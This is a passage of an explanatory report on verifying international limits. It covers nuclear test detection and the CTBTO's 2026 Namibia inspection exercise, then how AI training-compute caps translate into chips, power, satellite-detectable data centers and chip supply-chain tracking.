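Recordings from closer stations would help most. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network that is mostly closed to outsiders, and Paul Richards, a Columbia University seismologist, told Science that Chinese seismologists "surely have such data sets." With stations on several sides of the source, analysts could locate the two events, estimate their depth and compare P and S waves in different directions. An event that was too deep could not have been an explosion. Finding a shallow explosion at the test site would support the American account but would not show whether the explosion was nuclear.

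Satellite images have been inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. They noted that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in the tunnels without visible signs. Equipment brought in and removed between those dates would also not appear in either image. An image of workers installing a containment vessel would be stronger evidence, as would intercepted conversations among weapons scientists.

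Radioactive debris could show that the explosion was nuclear, but US officials have not said whether their sampling aircraft found any after June 2020. Kitov expects gas from a decoupled test in hard rock to leak through cracks and make the test easy to detect, but the National Research Council was less confident that such leaks would be detectable. New air samples would be useless because even argon-37 had gone through more than 60 half-lives by late 2026.

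### On-site inspection and the Namibia exercise

Inspectors at Lop Nur could still look for a cavity. Science describes instruments that measure small changes in gravity and in the ground's electrical resistance, either of which can indicate a cavity. Other teams send vibrations into the ground and record how they return. But a cavity alone would not prove that a nuclear device had exploded there, so inspectors would also have to find longer-lived radioactive debris, which might remain underground.

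They would also need a better idea of where to look. The treaty allows an area of at most 1,000 square kilometers. A square of that size has sides of about 32 km and could not include both locations the CTBTO published.

No state can demand such an inspection yet, because the duty to admit inspectors begins only when the treaty enters into force. China's weaker duty as a signatory does not require it to accept inspectors, though it could invite foreign experts on its own terms.

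In the meantime, the CTBTO is practicing on-site inspections. It scheduled its Namibia exercise for 10 October to 20 November 2026, after earlier large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014 (CTBTO 2025). New Era's *Namibia to support global nuclear test verification efforts* (2025) reported plans to fly in about 150 tonnes of equipment. *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*, by Summers and Bramnik, describes plans for an inspection area close to the legal maximum and a support center in Vienna.

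Floyd described the exercise to Kommersant in November, while it was under way. Experts from more than 60 countries played the inspectors, the inspected state, and the states that had requested the inspection. The organizers had placed physical evidence around the area, and the teams practiced searching for it and documenting its chain of custody, so that nobody could later claim tampering. Floyd valued the role-play because planners cannot foresee everything on paper. The exercise used no nuclear material, so it could not test whether inspectors would find the traces of a real decoupled explosion.

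## How does a limit on training compute translate into chips, time and power?

A monitor has to calculate the FLOP total of a training run from four other quantities:

C = N × R × U × T

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and R is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s. U is utilization, the share of that peak speed the run achieves, and T is the length of the run in seconds.

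### From FLOP to chips

The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022. Its peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15. Large training runs fall well short of this peak because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and hardware, puts typical utilization at 30 to 50 percent of peak.

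At 40 percent utilization, one H100 supplies 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, takes about 2,900 H100s if it lasts 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, takes about 29,000 in the same time. The smaller run would need about 3,900 chips at 30 percent utilization and 2,300 at 50 percent.

The number format matters more. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Using 8-bit numbers would therefore halve the number of chips needed in both examples. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for studying data centers says that most leading developers probably train with them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, the formula gives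 a run of about 145 days with 16-bit numbers, or 72 days with 8-bit numbers.

A treaty would therefore have to say which operations count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft that uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer then could not halve its declared total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

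### From chips to megawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP then needs about 4 megawatts (MW), and the run of 10^26 FLOP about 40 MW.

Other sources convert chips to power differently. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, equates 10,000 H100s with about 10 MW, or 1 kW per chip. At that rate, the two runs would need 3 and 29 MW. Epoch AI's data center method also allows for other computing equipment and for the extra cooling a site needs at its peak. Applied to the H100, it gives 1.7 to 2 kW per chip. A monitor who knew only a site's power supply could therefore be wrong by a factor of two about the number of H100s inside if they assumed the wrong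 overheads.

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a training run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 96 gigawatt-hours regardless of how long it lasts, but a longer run needs fewer chips and less power. Over one year, the run would need about 7,900 H100s and 11 megawatts. Over three years, it would need about 2,600 H100s and less than 4 megawatts, which is below the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellite images reliably reveal a data center.

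Commercial developers have good reasons not to spend three years on a training run. Competitors release new models, and better chips and methods make a slow run obsolete before it ends. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that runs could last longer than a year if developers expected hardware and algorithms to improve more slowly. A treaty that slowed AI development might create those conditions, so current run lengths are a poor guide to how long an evader would wait.

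The chips do not all have to be in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers.

A developer needs fewer chips if it uses newer ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined speed of 2 million H100s. Each TPU is therefore about as fast as 2.5 H100s on average, so about 11,600 TPUs could replace the 29,000 H100s in the example.

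How much power newer chips save depends on how much computation they do per unit of energy. One of Nvidia's newer 72-chip server racks draws more than 100 kilowatts, or at least 1.4 kilowatts per chip. An H100 server draws about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, before cooling. If the newer chip were twice as fast, it could do the same training run in the same time with a little over half the power. A monitoring rule written in megawatts would therefore allow more training with each generation of chips.

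### The limits proposed for a treaty

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them, all from researchers and campaigners, contain numerical limits, and the highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest.

The strictest proposal is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22 FLOP. They cite the 1974 limit of 150 kt on nuclear tests as a precedent for numerical caps. They want the United States and China to lead a halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans, which they fear could cause human extinction.

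*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 FLOP as a possible initial ceiling. The highest proposed bans, at 10^27 FLOP, are in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, updated 2025). Both would also require a license above 10^25 FLOP.

The table shows what facility each total implies, assuming H100s with 16-bit numbers, 40 percent utilization and 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

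| Training compute | Where the figure appears | 100-day run | One-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban: Scher and colleagues | 290 chips, 0.4 MW | 80 chips, 0.1 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | Possible ceiling: Al Ramiah and colleagues; license: Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre | 2,900 chips, 4 MW | 790 chips, 1.1 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's reporting law | 29,000 chips, 40 MW | 7,900 chips, 11 MW |
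| 10^27 FLOP | Ban: Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre | 290,000 chips, 400 MW | 79,000 chips, 110 MW |

Exceeding the highest limit within 100 days would take one of the world's larger data centers, while exceeding the lowest would take no more power than four of Nvidia's newer racks use.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and because better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The draft does not try to recall them, but it bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train existing models further, an amount 29 H100s could supply in 100 days. As with nuclear tests, a lower limit prevents more of the activity it targets but makes violations much easier to hide.

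### Limiting the hardware instead

A treaty could also limit how fast a developer can compute by capping the number of chips in a connected group, called a cluster, or their combined peak speed in FLOP/s. An inspector can count chips before a training run begins, whereas checking a FLOP total requires a record of everything the chips did.

Three of the four proposals cap both computing speed and total compute. The table shows how long the largest permitted cluster would take to reach the banned total, under the same assumptions as before.

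| Proposal | Largest cluster allowed | Equivalent in H100s | Time to reach the banned total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s outside monitored sites | 16 | 5 years (10^24 FLOP) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 8 years (10^27 FLOP) |
| Aguirre | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 290 days (10^27 FLOP) |

Scher and colleagues themselves assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, which shortens the five years to two. A cluster of 16 H100s would then pass their monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. They accept this because they consider models of that size harmless with current algorithms.

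Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 older Nvidia chips with a combined speed of about 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Miotti's and Aguirre's speed caps would both have allowed that cluster. The cluster that trained Grok 4 was roughly at Aguirre's cap and ten times Miotti's.

A speed cap slows violators but does not stop them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time, so no particular number of chips is a natural place to set the limit. The cap also restricts lawful work, because a company that serves millions of users needs large clusters for inference. Scher and colleagues would allow such clusters in monitored facilities.

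The drafters must also define a cluster, or an evader could split one into smaller groups and connect them. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second, but only if their network connections exceeded 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The draft by Scher and colleagues is broader. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work on a task together. It also limits the chips' total memory.

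Very low caps begin to affect consumer goods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* equates 100 high-end gaming graphics cards with 33 H100s, so about 48 such cards would reach the 16-chip limit. To enforce that limit, a government would have to know whether anyone was collecting dozens of gaming cards.

### How well outsiders estimate known models

Most developers of leading models publish test scores but not training compute. Outsiders' estimates of that compute show how accurate the arithmetic is when nobody is trying to hide a data center.

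One of Epoch AI's three methods is the formula above. OpenAI said in 2020 that it had trained its image-generating model, ImageGPT, for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Multiplying this by the chip's peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, an assumed utilization of 30 percent and the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Another method is to count the arithmetic operations that the model's design requires. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

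Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind most present language models, in 2017. Their model had 213 million parameters and trained on about 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18. The rule's estimate is too high here because some parameters are used only to look up words and require almost no arithmetic. Epoch AI prefers counting operations to the hardware formula because counting does not require a guess about utilization, but an outsider can do it only if the developer reveals the model's size and the amount of data.

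For closed models, Epoch AI often has to estimate training compute from test scores. It plots the scores of models with known training compute against that compute, fits a curve for each test, and reads off the compute that corresponds to a new model's scores. This assumes that the new model was trained about as efficiently as the others. A developer with a better algorithm would get higher scores from the same compute, so the estimate would be too high.

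Epoch AI attaches a 90 percent range to each confidence label in its database.

| Label | Error factor | Range around an estimate of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10 | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | 31 | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 |

Even the narrowest range is much wider than the factor of 1.5 to 1.6, at 95 percent confidence, that the Office of Technology Assessment gave for uncalibrated yield estimates of Soviet explosions. If a speculative estimate puts a model at 10^26 FLOP, the model could be below the European threshold or above the highest threshold proposed for a ban. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because Epoch AI had only second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run.

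Large errors matter most for models near a legal limit. Epoch AI puts Aramco Metabrain AI, a model from the Saudi oil company, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and calls the estimate low-precision. If the true figure were 10 percent lower, the model would fall below the European threshold.

Part of the difficulty is that data centers do many things besides training. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of a data center's computing power demand to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These estimates are fairly accurate, but we can't tell from them how long the chips worked on a particular model. We also can't infer the size of a developer's largest run from its total use of compute. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of the earlier GPT-4.5, but probably more for the whole project, including experiments.

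Public estimates have not kept up with the newest models. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run. In September it began publishing estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), but these combine research, training and inference. In November it tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on office tasks, but none of the ten newest publications on its site in early December estimated either model's training compute.

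The size of the largest training run of mid-2026 can only be extrapolated. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than double the highest threshold anyone has proposed for a ban.

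## Can satellites and electricity data find an undeclared AI data center?

A monitor can convert chips or megawatts into FLOP only for a data center it knows about, so it must first find any site that a state leaves out of its declaration. Satellite images can probably reveal a site that draws more than about 10 MW if nobody has tried to disguise it. There is less public evidence about detecting smaller sites, and almost none about detecting deliberately hidden ones.

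### What a data center looks like from above

Construction is the earliest sign of a data center. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and roof, and then install cooling and electrical equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same ground many times in that period, and their images are free. But early construction reveals little about a building's purpose. At one site in the United Arab Emirates, an image taken five months before the owner announced a data center showed only fenced yards and temporary storage units.

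Cooling equipment is more distinctive. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the machines that remove it usually sit beside the building or on its roof. Cooling towers look like blocks with a row of large round fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are smaller boxes with many small fans.

Backup generators and a substation help confirm the identification. The generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the building and have no fans. The substation, which lowers the voltage from the grid, is typically a gray lot with transformers and steel frames, although in China and the Emirates it is often indoors. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, generators and a substation together, because warehouses and factories rarely have all three. Trucks and loading bays around the edges suggest a warehouse.

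How much an analyst can see in a satellite image depends on the size of its pixels. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square meters, or 20 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, where each pixel covers 10 by 10 meters. Analysts need pixels of about 50 cm to recognize the equipment, and 30 cm or less to count the fans on a chiller. Commercial images this sharp cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging all of China once would cost more than $140 million, so research institutes buy images of places they already suspect. A government with its own satellites does not pay per square kilometer, but its analysts still have to search the images.

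Heat can show whether a finished building is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling never stop. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with 3.5-meter pixels, about 160 of which would cover a 2,000-square-meter building. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful signals at that resolution but lists thermal imaging as a subject for further research.

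*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a blog post by SynMax, which sells such monitoring, describes a 50 MW building at the Vineland campus with a reported startup date of October 2025. In March 2026, drone pictures showed its cooling units fully installed, but SynMax's thermal review classified it as not operational. If the building had been full of H100s, a monitor who relied on the reported date would have overestimated its computation by nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

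### From cooling fans to computing power

Epoch AI uses cooling equipment to estimate how much computing a site can do. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher there, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that direct information about power is often missing. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling unit, measure it and count its fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of several hundred products then gives the unit's cooling capacity. The next steps are two formulas:

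IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak overhead

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI assumes a peak overhead of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information. To estimate the number of chips, it estimates which chips the owner had bought by the previous quarter and divides the IT power by the power each of those chips needs, including its share of the server's power.

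One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model puts its cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW of cooling by standard conversions. For the whole site, Epoch AI estimates 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity would grow more than fourfold while power rose by two-thirds, because Google would be installing newer chips. A monitor who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong chip generation could therefore still be far off on computing capacity.

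The cooling model has performed well so far. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the estimate, depending on how hard the equipment runs. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true capacity, the estimates were almost exactly right. In other cases, they were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference figure, such as one calculated from a known number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference figures, so the agreement probably overstates the model's accuracy.

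Larger errors come from misreading the equipment. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower formula to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Using several sources reduces the risk of such mistakes. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

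Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that its survey covered 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026 the estimate had risen to 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is missing because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, not because searches failed to find it. Epoch AI acknowledges that its survey omits many sites below 100 MW.

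The survey also depends heavily on leads that a monitor might lack in a secretive country. Epoch AI learned of Amazon's data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, from *The New York Times*. Its analysts then searched satellite images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites without a lead, such as the Amazon and Microsoft data centers they noticed while looking for a Meta data center nearby in Ohio.

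### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists examined two known sites in detail. The first is a 100 MW data center planned by the developer Khazna in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground. A satellite image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the announcement was accurate.

In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion around August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures," but it also postponed its target date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026. A treaty monitor could check a declared construction schedule in the same way.

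The second site is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which held about 200,000 AI chips. The analyst identified three substations in an image from October 2025. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one of them. Another was about the same size, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity, and the utility's announcements supported this. From the cooling equipment, the analyst estimated a total of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. This is not an independent test of Epoch AI's method, because the analyst used that method and had contributed to Epoch AI's survey.

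In April 2025, photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at the Memphis site, when the permits on offer covered only 15. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and the satellite image from October showed 12. Aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images and can show a building from the side, but a monitor would need another country's permission to fly over its territory.

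In both cases, the analyst knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers visible-light images much better for tracking construction than for finding unknown data centers, because even very large halls may look too generic to identify.

### Where small data centers disappear

One experiment supports a more optimistic conclusion. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested an image classifier that sorts pictures of buildings into data centers and everything else. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed every one below. The four it missed were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of them was a small university cluster.

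Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the sample contained, and a perfect score on those sites means little without that number. If the classifier recognized ten out of ten, its true success rate could be as low as 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A hundred out of a hundred would raise that minimum to 97 percent. The four misses are also weak evidence that the method cannot detect small sites, since a classifier that recognized half of such sites would miss all four about one time in 16. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true detection limit could be well below 10 MW.

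They also do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers. In a search of a million buildings, a program that misidentified one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false leads. Recognizing a data center in a picture is therefore easier than finding one in a country, which may explain why the Federation of American Scientists is less hopeful.

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 analysis also gives a physical reason for a limit near 10 MW. The table shows how the visible signs of an unconcealed facility fade as it gets smaller.

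| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Visibility to satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Like that at 10,000, in larger numbers | Detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Hard to distinguish |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign |

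The type of cooling tower used by a 10 MW data center is economical only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A tall array of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore suspicious. But a facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

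Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open-research analysis. That analysis shows that a facility of that size can be detected, but does not establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they disclose.

### How much training fits below the limit

At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, the 10,000 H100s in a 10 MW facility perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is three and a half times the European Union's threshold and about a third of California's. The next table shows how long such a site would need to reach the thresholds in the proposed bans.

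| Proposed ban | Time needed at 10 MW |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years |

Satellites are therefore well suited to monitoring a ban on training runs at 10^27 FLOP. They offer little help with a ban at 10^24 FLOP, because about 290 H100s in an ordinary-looking building could reach that total in 100 days.

Newer chips will allow more training below the limit. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, a 10 MW facility would hold about 19,000 H100-equivalents and could supply nearly 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

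### What electricity records add

Data centers draw a large, nearly constant amount of power, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utilities and grid operators hold the meter readings that show this pattern. Some information about planned connections is public. For example, the American grid operator MISO reported many upcoming data centers in 2024. But a foreign monitor could not normally see individual customers' readings without the utility's cooperation, which in many countries would mean the government's cooperation.

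Even with full access, the monitor would have to distinguish data centers from other steady users of electricity. At 10 MW, these include aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospitals and university campuses. Cryptocurrency mines are probably the hardest to tell from data centers, because they too are buildings full of computers that run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and individual sites of up to 500 MW.

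The number of candidates grows quickly at smaller sizes. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide drew more than 10 MW, though they thought this was probably too low because it left out some company-owned and Chinese sites. With the cutoff lowered to 0.1 MW, their estimate rose to between 10,000 and 30,000. A steady load of 1 MW could also belong to a cold-storage warehouse, a supermarket or a telephone exchange. At 0.1 MW, a data center would not stand out among millions of electricity customers in the United States alone.

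A site that generates its own electricity does not appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation a relatively simple way to evade power monitoring at any scale. At a large site, however, the generators are visible, as the turbines in Memphis were.

Electricity records are most useful when combined with images. A plain building with a 10 MW load deserves a closer look, and so does one with too many cooling towers and no large electricity account. If each method missed 30 percent of sites and the misses were unrelated, the two together would miss only 9 percent. But a state hiding a site would try to defeat both methods at once, so this calculation does not apply to concealed facilities.

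Other sensors mostly help once a monitor suspects a particular site. Instruments can pick up vibrations from a building's compressors and fans, even underground, but only if someone places them nearby. Intercepting internet traffic is less promising, because the heavy exchange of data during training stays inside the facility.

### Finding a site that someone has hidden

The owners of the data centers in Epoch AI's survey, Clymer's sample and the two case studies were not trying to conceal them. Many had announced their sites or applied for permits. High success rates for such sites are weak evidence of how many hidden ones a monitor would find. An AI equivalent of the Nevada decoupling experiment would require analysts to find a disguised data center without being told where it was, and almost no public research has tested this.

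Still, there is a strong case that the largest sites cannot stay secret. A 1 GW site uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. At Epoch AI's typical costs, it would take about $30 billion to build and equip. Meta's planned 1 GW Hyperion data center would cover an area almost the size of Manhattan. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a proposed US–Chinese agreement on AI, argues that most AI chips are hard to hide because they are in giant data centers. An evader would have to conceal the building work, the power supply, the heat and the workforce, possibly for years, and as with decoupled nuclear tests, one failure could expose the whole effort.

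A state could more plausibly disguise an undeclared AI data center as another kind of data center than hide it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellites are unlikely to distinguish the two. The monitor would then know that the building existed but not whether it was used for AI.

Smaller sites are harder to detect. At Epoch AI's rates, a 10 MW data center costs about $300 million, which many governments could afford, and it may fit inside an existing industrial building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be hard to hide. They say the effect of deliberate concealment is highly uncertain and has not been studied enough.

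The AI Futures Project, the group behind the proposed agreement, has estimated that China, if it prepared for a year, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range, quoted in a comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, is meant to have an 80 percent chance of containing the true value. The estimate comes from a model built on the group's judgments, and the post acknowledges that team members had different intuitions.

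The same comment gives the middle estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That much computing power would need about 650 MW even with the chips Epoch AI expects in Omaha in 2028, so the project would have to hide one enormous site or divide the chips among many smaller ones.

*Introducing Plan A* predicts that investigators could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly through manufacturers' customer records. Epoch AI has counted about 20 million advanced AI chips worldwide, so the remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips. If these were only as fast as H100s and worked together, they could perform about 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which is the highest limit in any of the proposed bans.

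## Can chip production and shipment records reveal hidden compute?

A concealed data center still needs AI chips, and few companies can make them. A monitor who knew how many of these chips exist and where each one went would not have to identify the building by its cooling equipment. Several treaty proposals therefore start with the chips. The United States has partly tested this idea since 2022 by trying to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China.

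### Why proposals track chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centers. Developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so a monitor who finds only the largest data centers may miss a large training run. Chips are also more directly tied than data centers to the activity a treaty would restrict, and their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

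The monitor would first locate the chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring factories, and then make sure they stay there. The simplest way is for inspectors to count the chips in each data center and install cameras to show that none leave.

As a further advantage, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes straight from the factory to a monitored site, the hidden stock cannot grow after the treaty begins, so the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, at the start. Their scheme would also prohibit transfers to unmonitored places by default and halt production at any factory that nobody can track.

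### Where the supply chain narrows

A leading AI chip combines processor silicon with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. The table covers the production of such a chip, from the machines that print its circuits to the finished server. The dominant companies are those that Koopmanschap and Barten list, and most of the exceptions come from Epoch AI's study of the Chinese company Huawei.

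| Stage | Dominant companies | What complicates counting |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | China makes AI chips with older machines |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC | SMIC does this in China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT in China is expanding production |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC | Huawei relies on other partners |
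| Server assembly | No small group | Chips pass through several companies |

Packaging is a natural stage at which to count chips, because the chips are then complete and few plants package them. Earlier stages of production provide a check on the count, because each type of chip needs a known amount of silicon, memory and packaging capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes comparing the amounts implied by its chip estimates with outside estimates of supply. A company that hid part of its output would also have to hide the components it used.

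Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build secretly. They expect this to remain true for the coming years.

Counting gets harder once chips leave the packaging plant. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a server assembler rather than the company that will use the chips. Some assemblers work in Johor, Malaysia, where Super Micro can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). Malaysia's trade minister said in 2025 that Washington had asked his country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips to make sure that the servers reached their stated destination and did not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025).

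### Who owns the world's AI chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many existing chips a monitor could account for. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

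The figures above are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, although they are labeled as chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* gives Chinese companies about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 1.12 million above. The often-quoted figure of 20 million therefore measures computing speed, not the number of devices.

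An inspector who counts chips has to record the model as well as the number, because models differ in computing power. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, these amount to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

"Traced" also overstates what Epoch AI did. Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's total sales mainly from its revenue and divided most of them among the largest buyers, using Nvidia's statements, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. It did not follow serial numbers from the factory to a data center. For 2025, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from about 11 to 13 percent, partly because Meta's spending had grown so quickly.

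Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks the ownership of chips, not their location or use. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so most of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use is listed under other companies. Even a complete list of owners would not tell a monitor which buildings held the chips.

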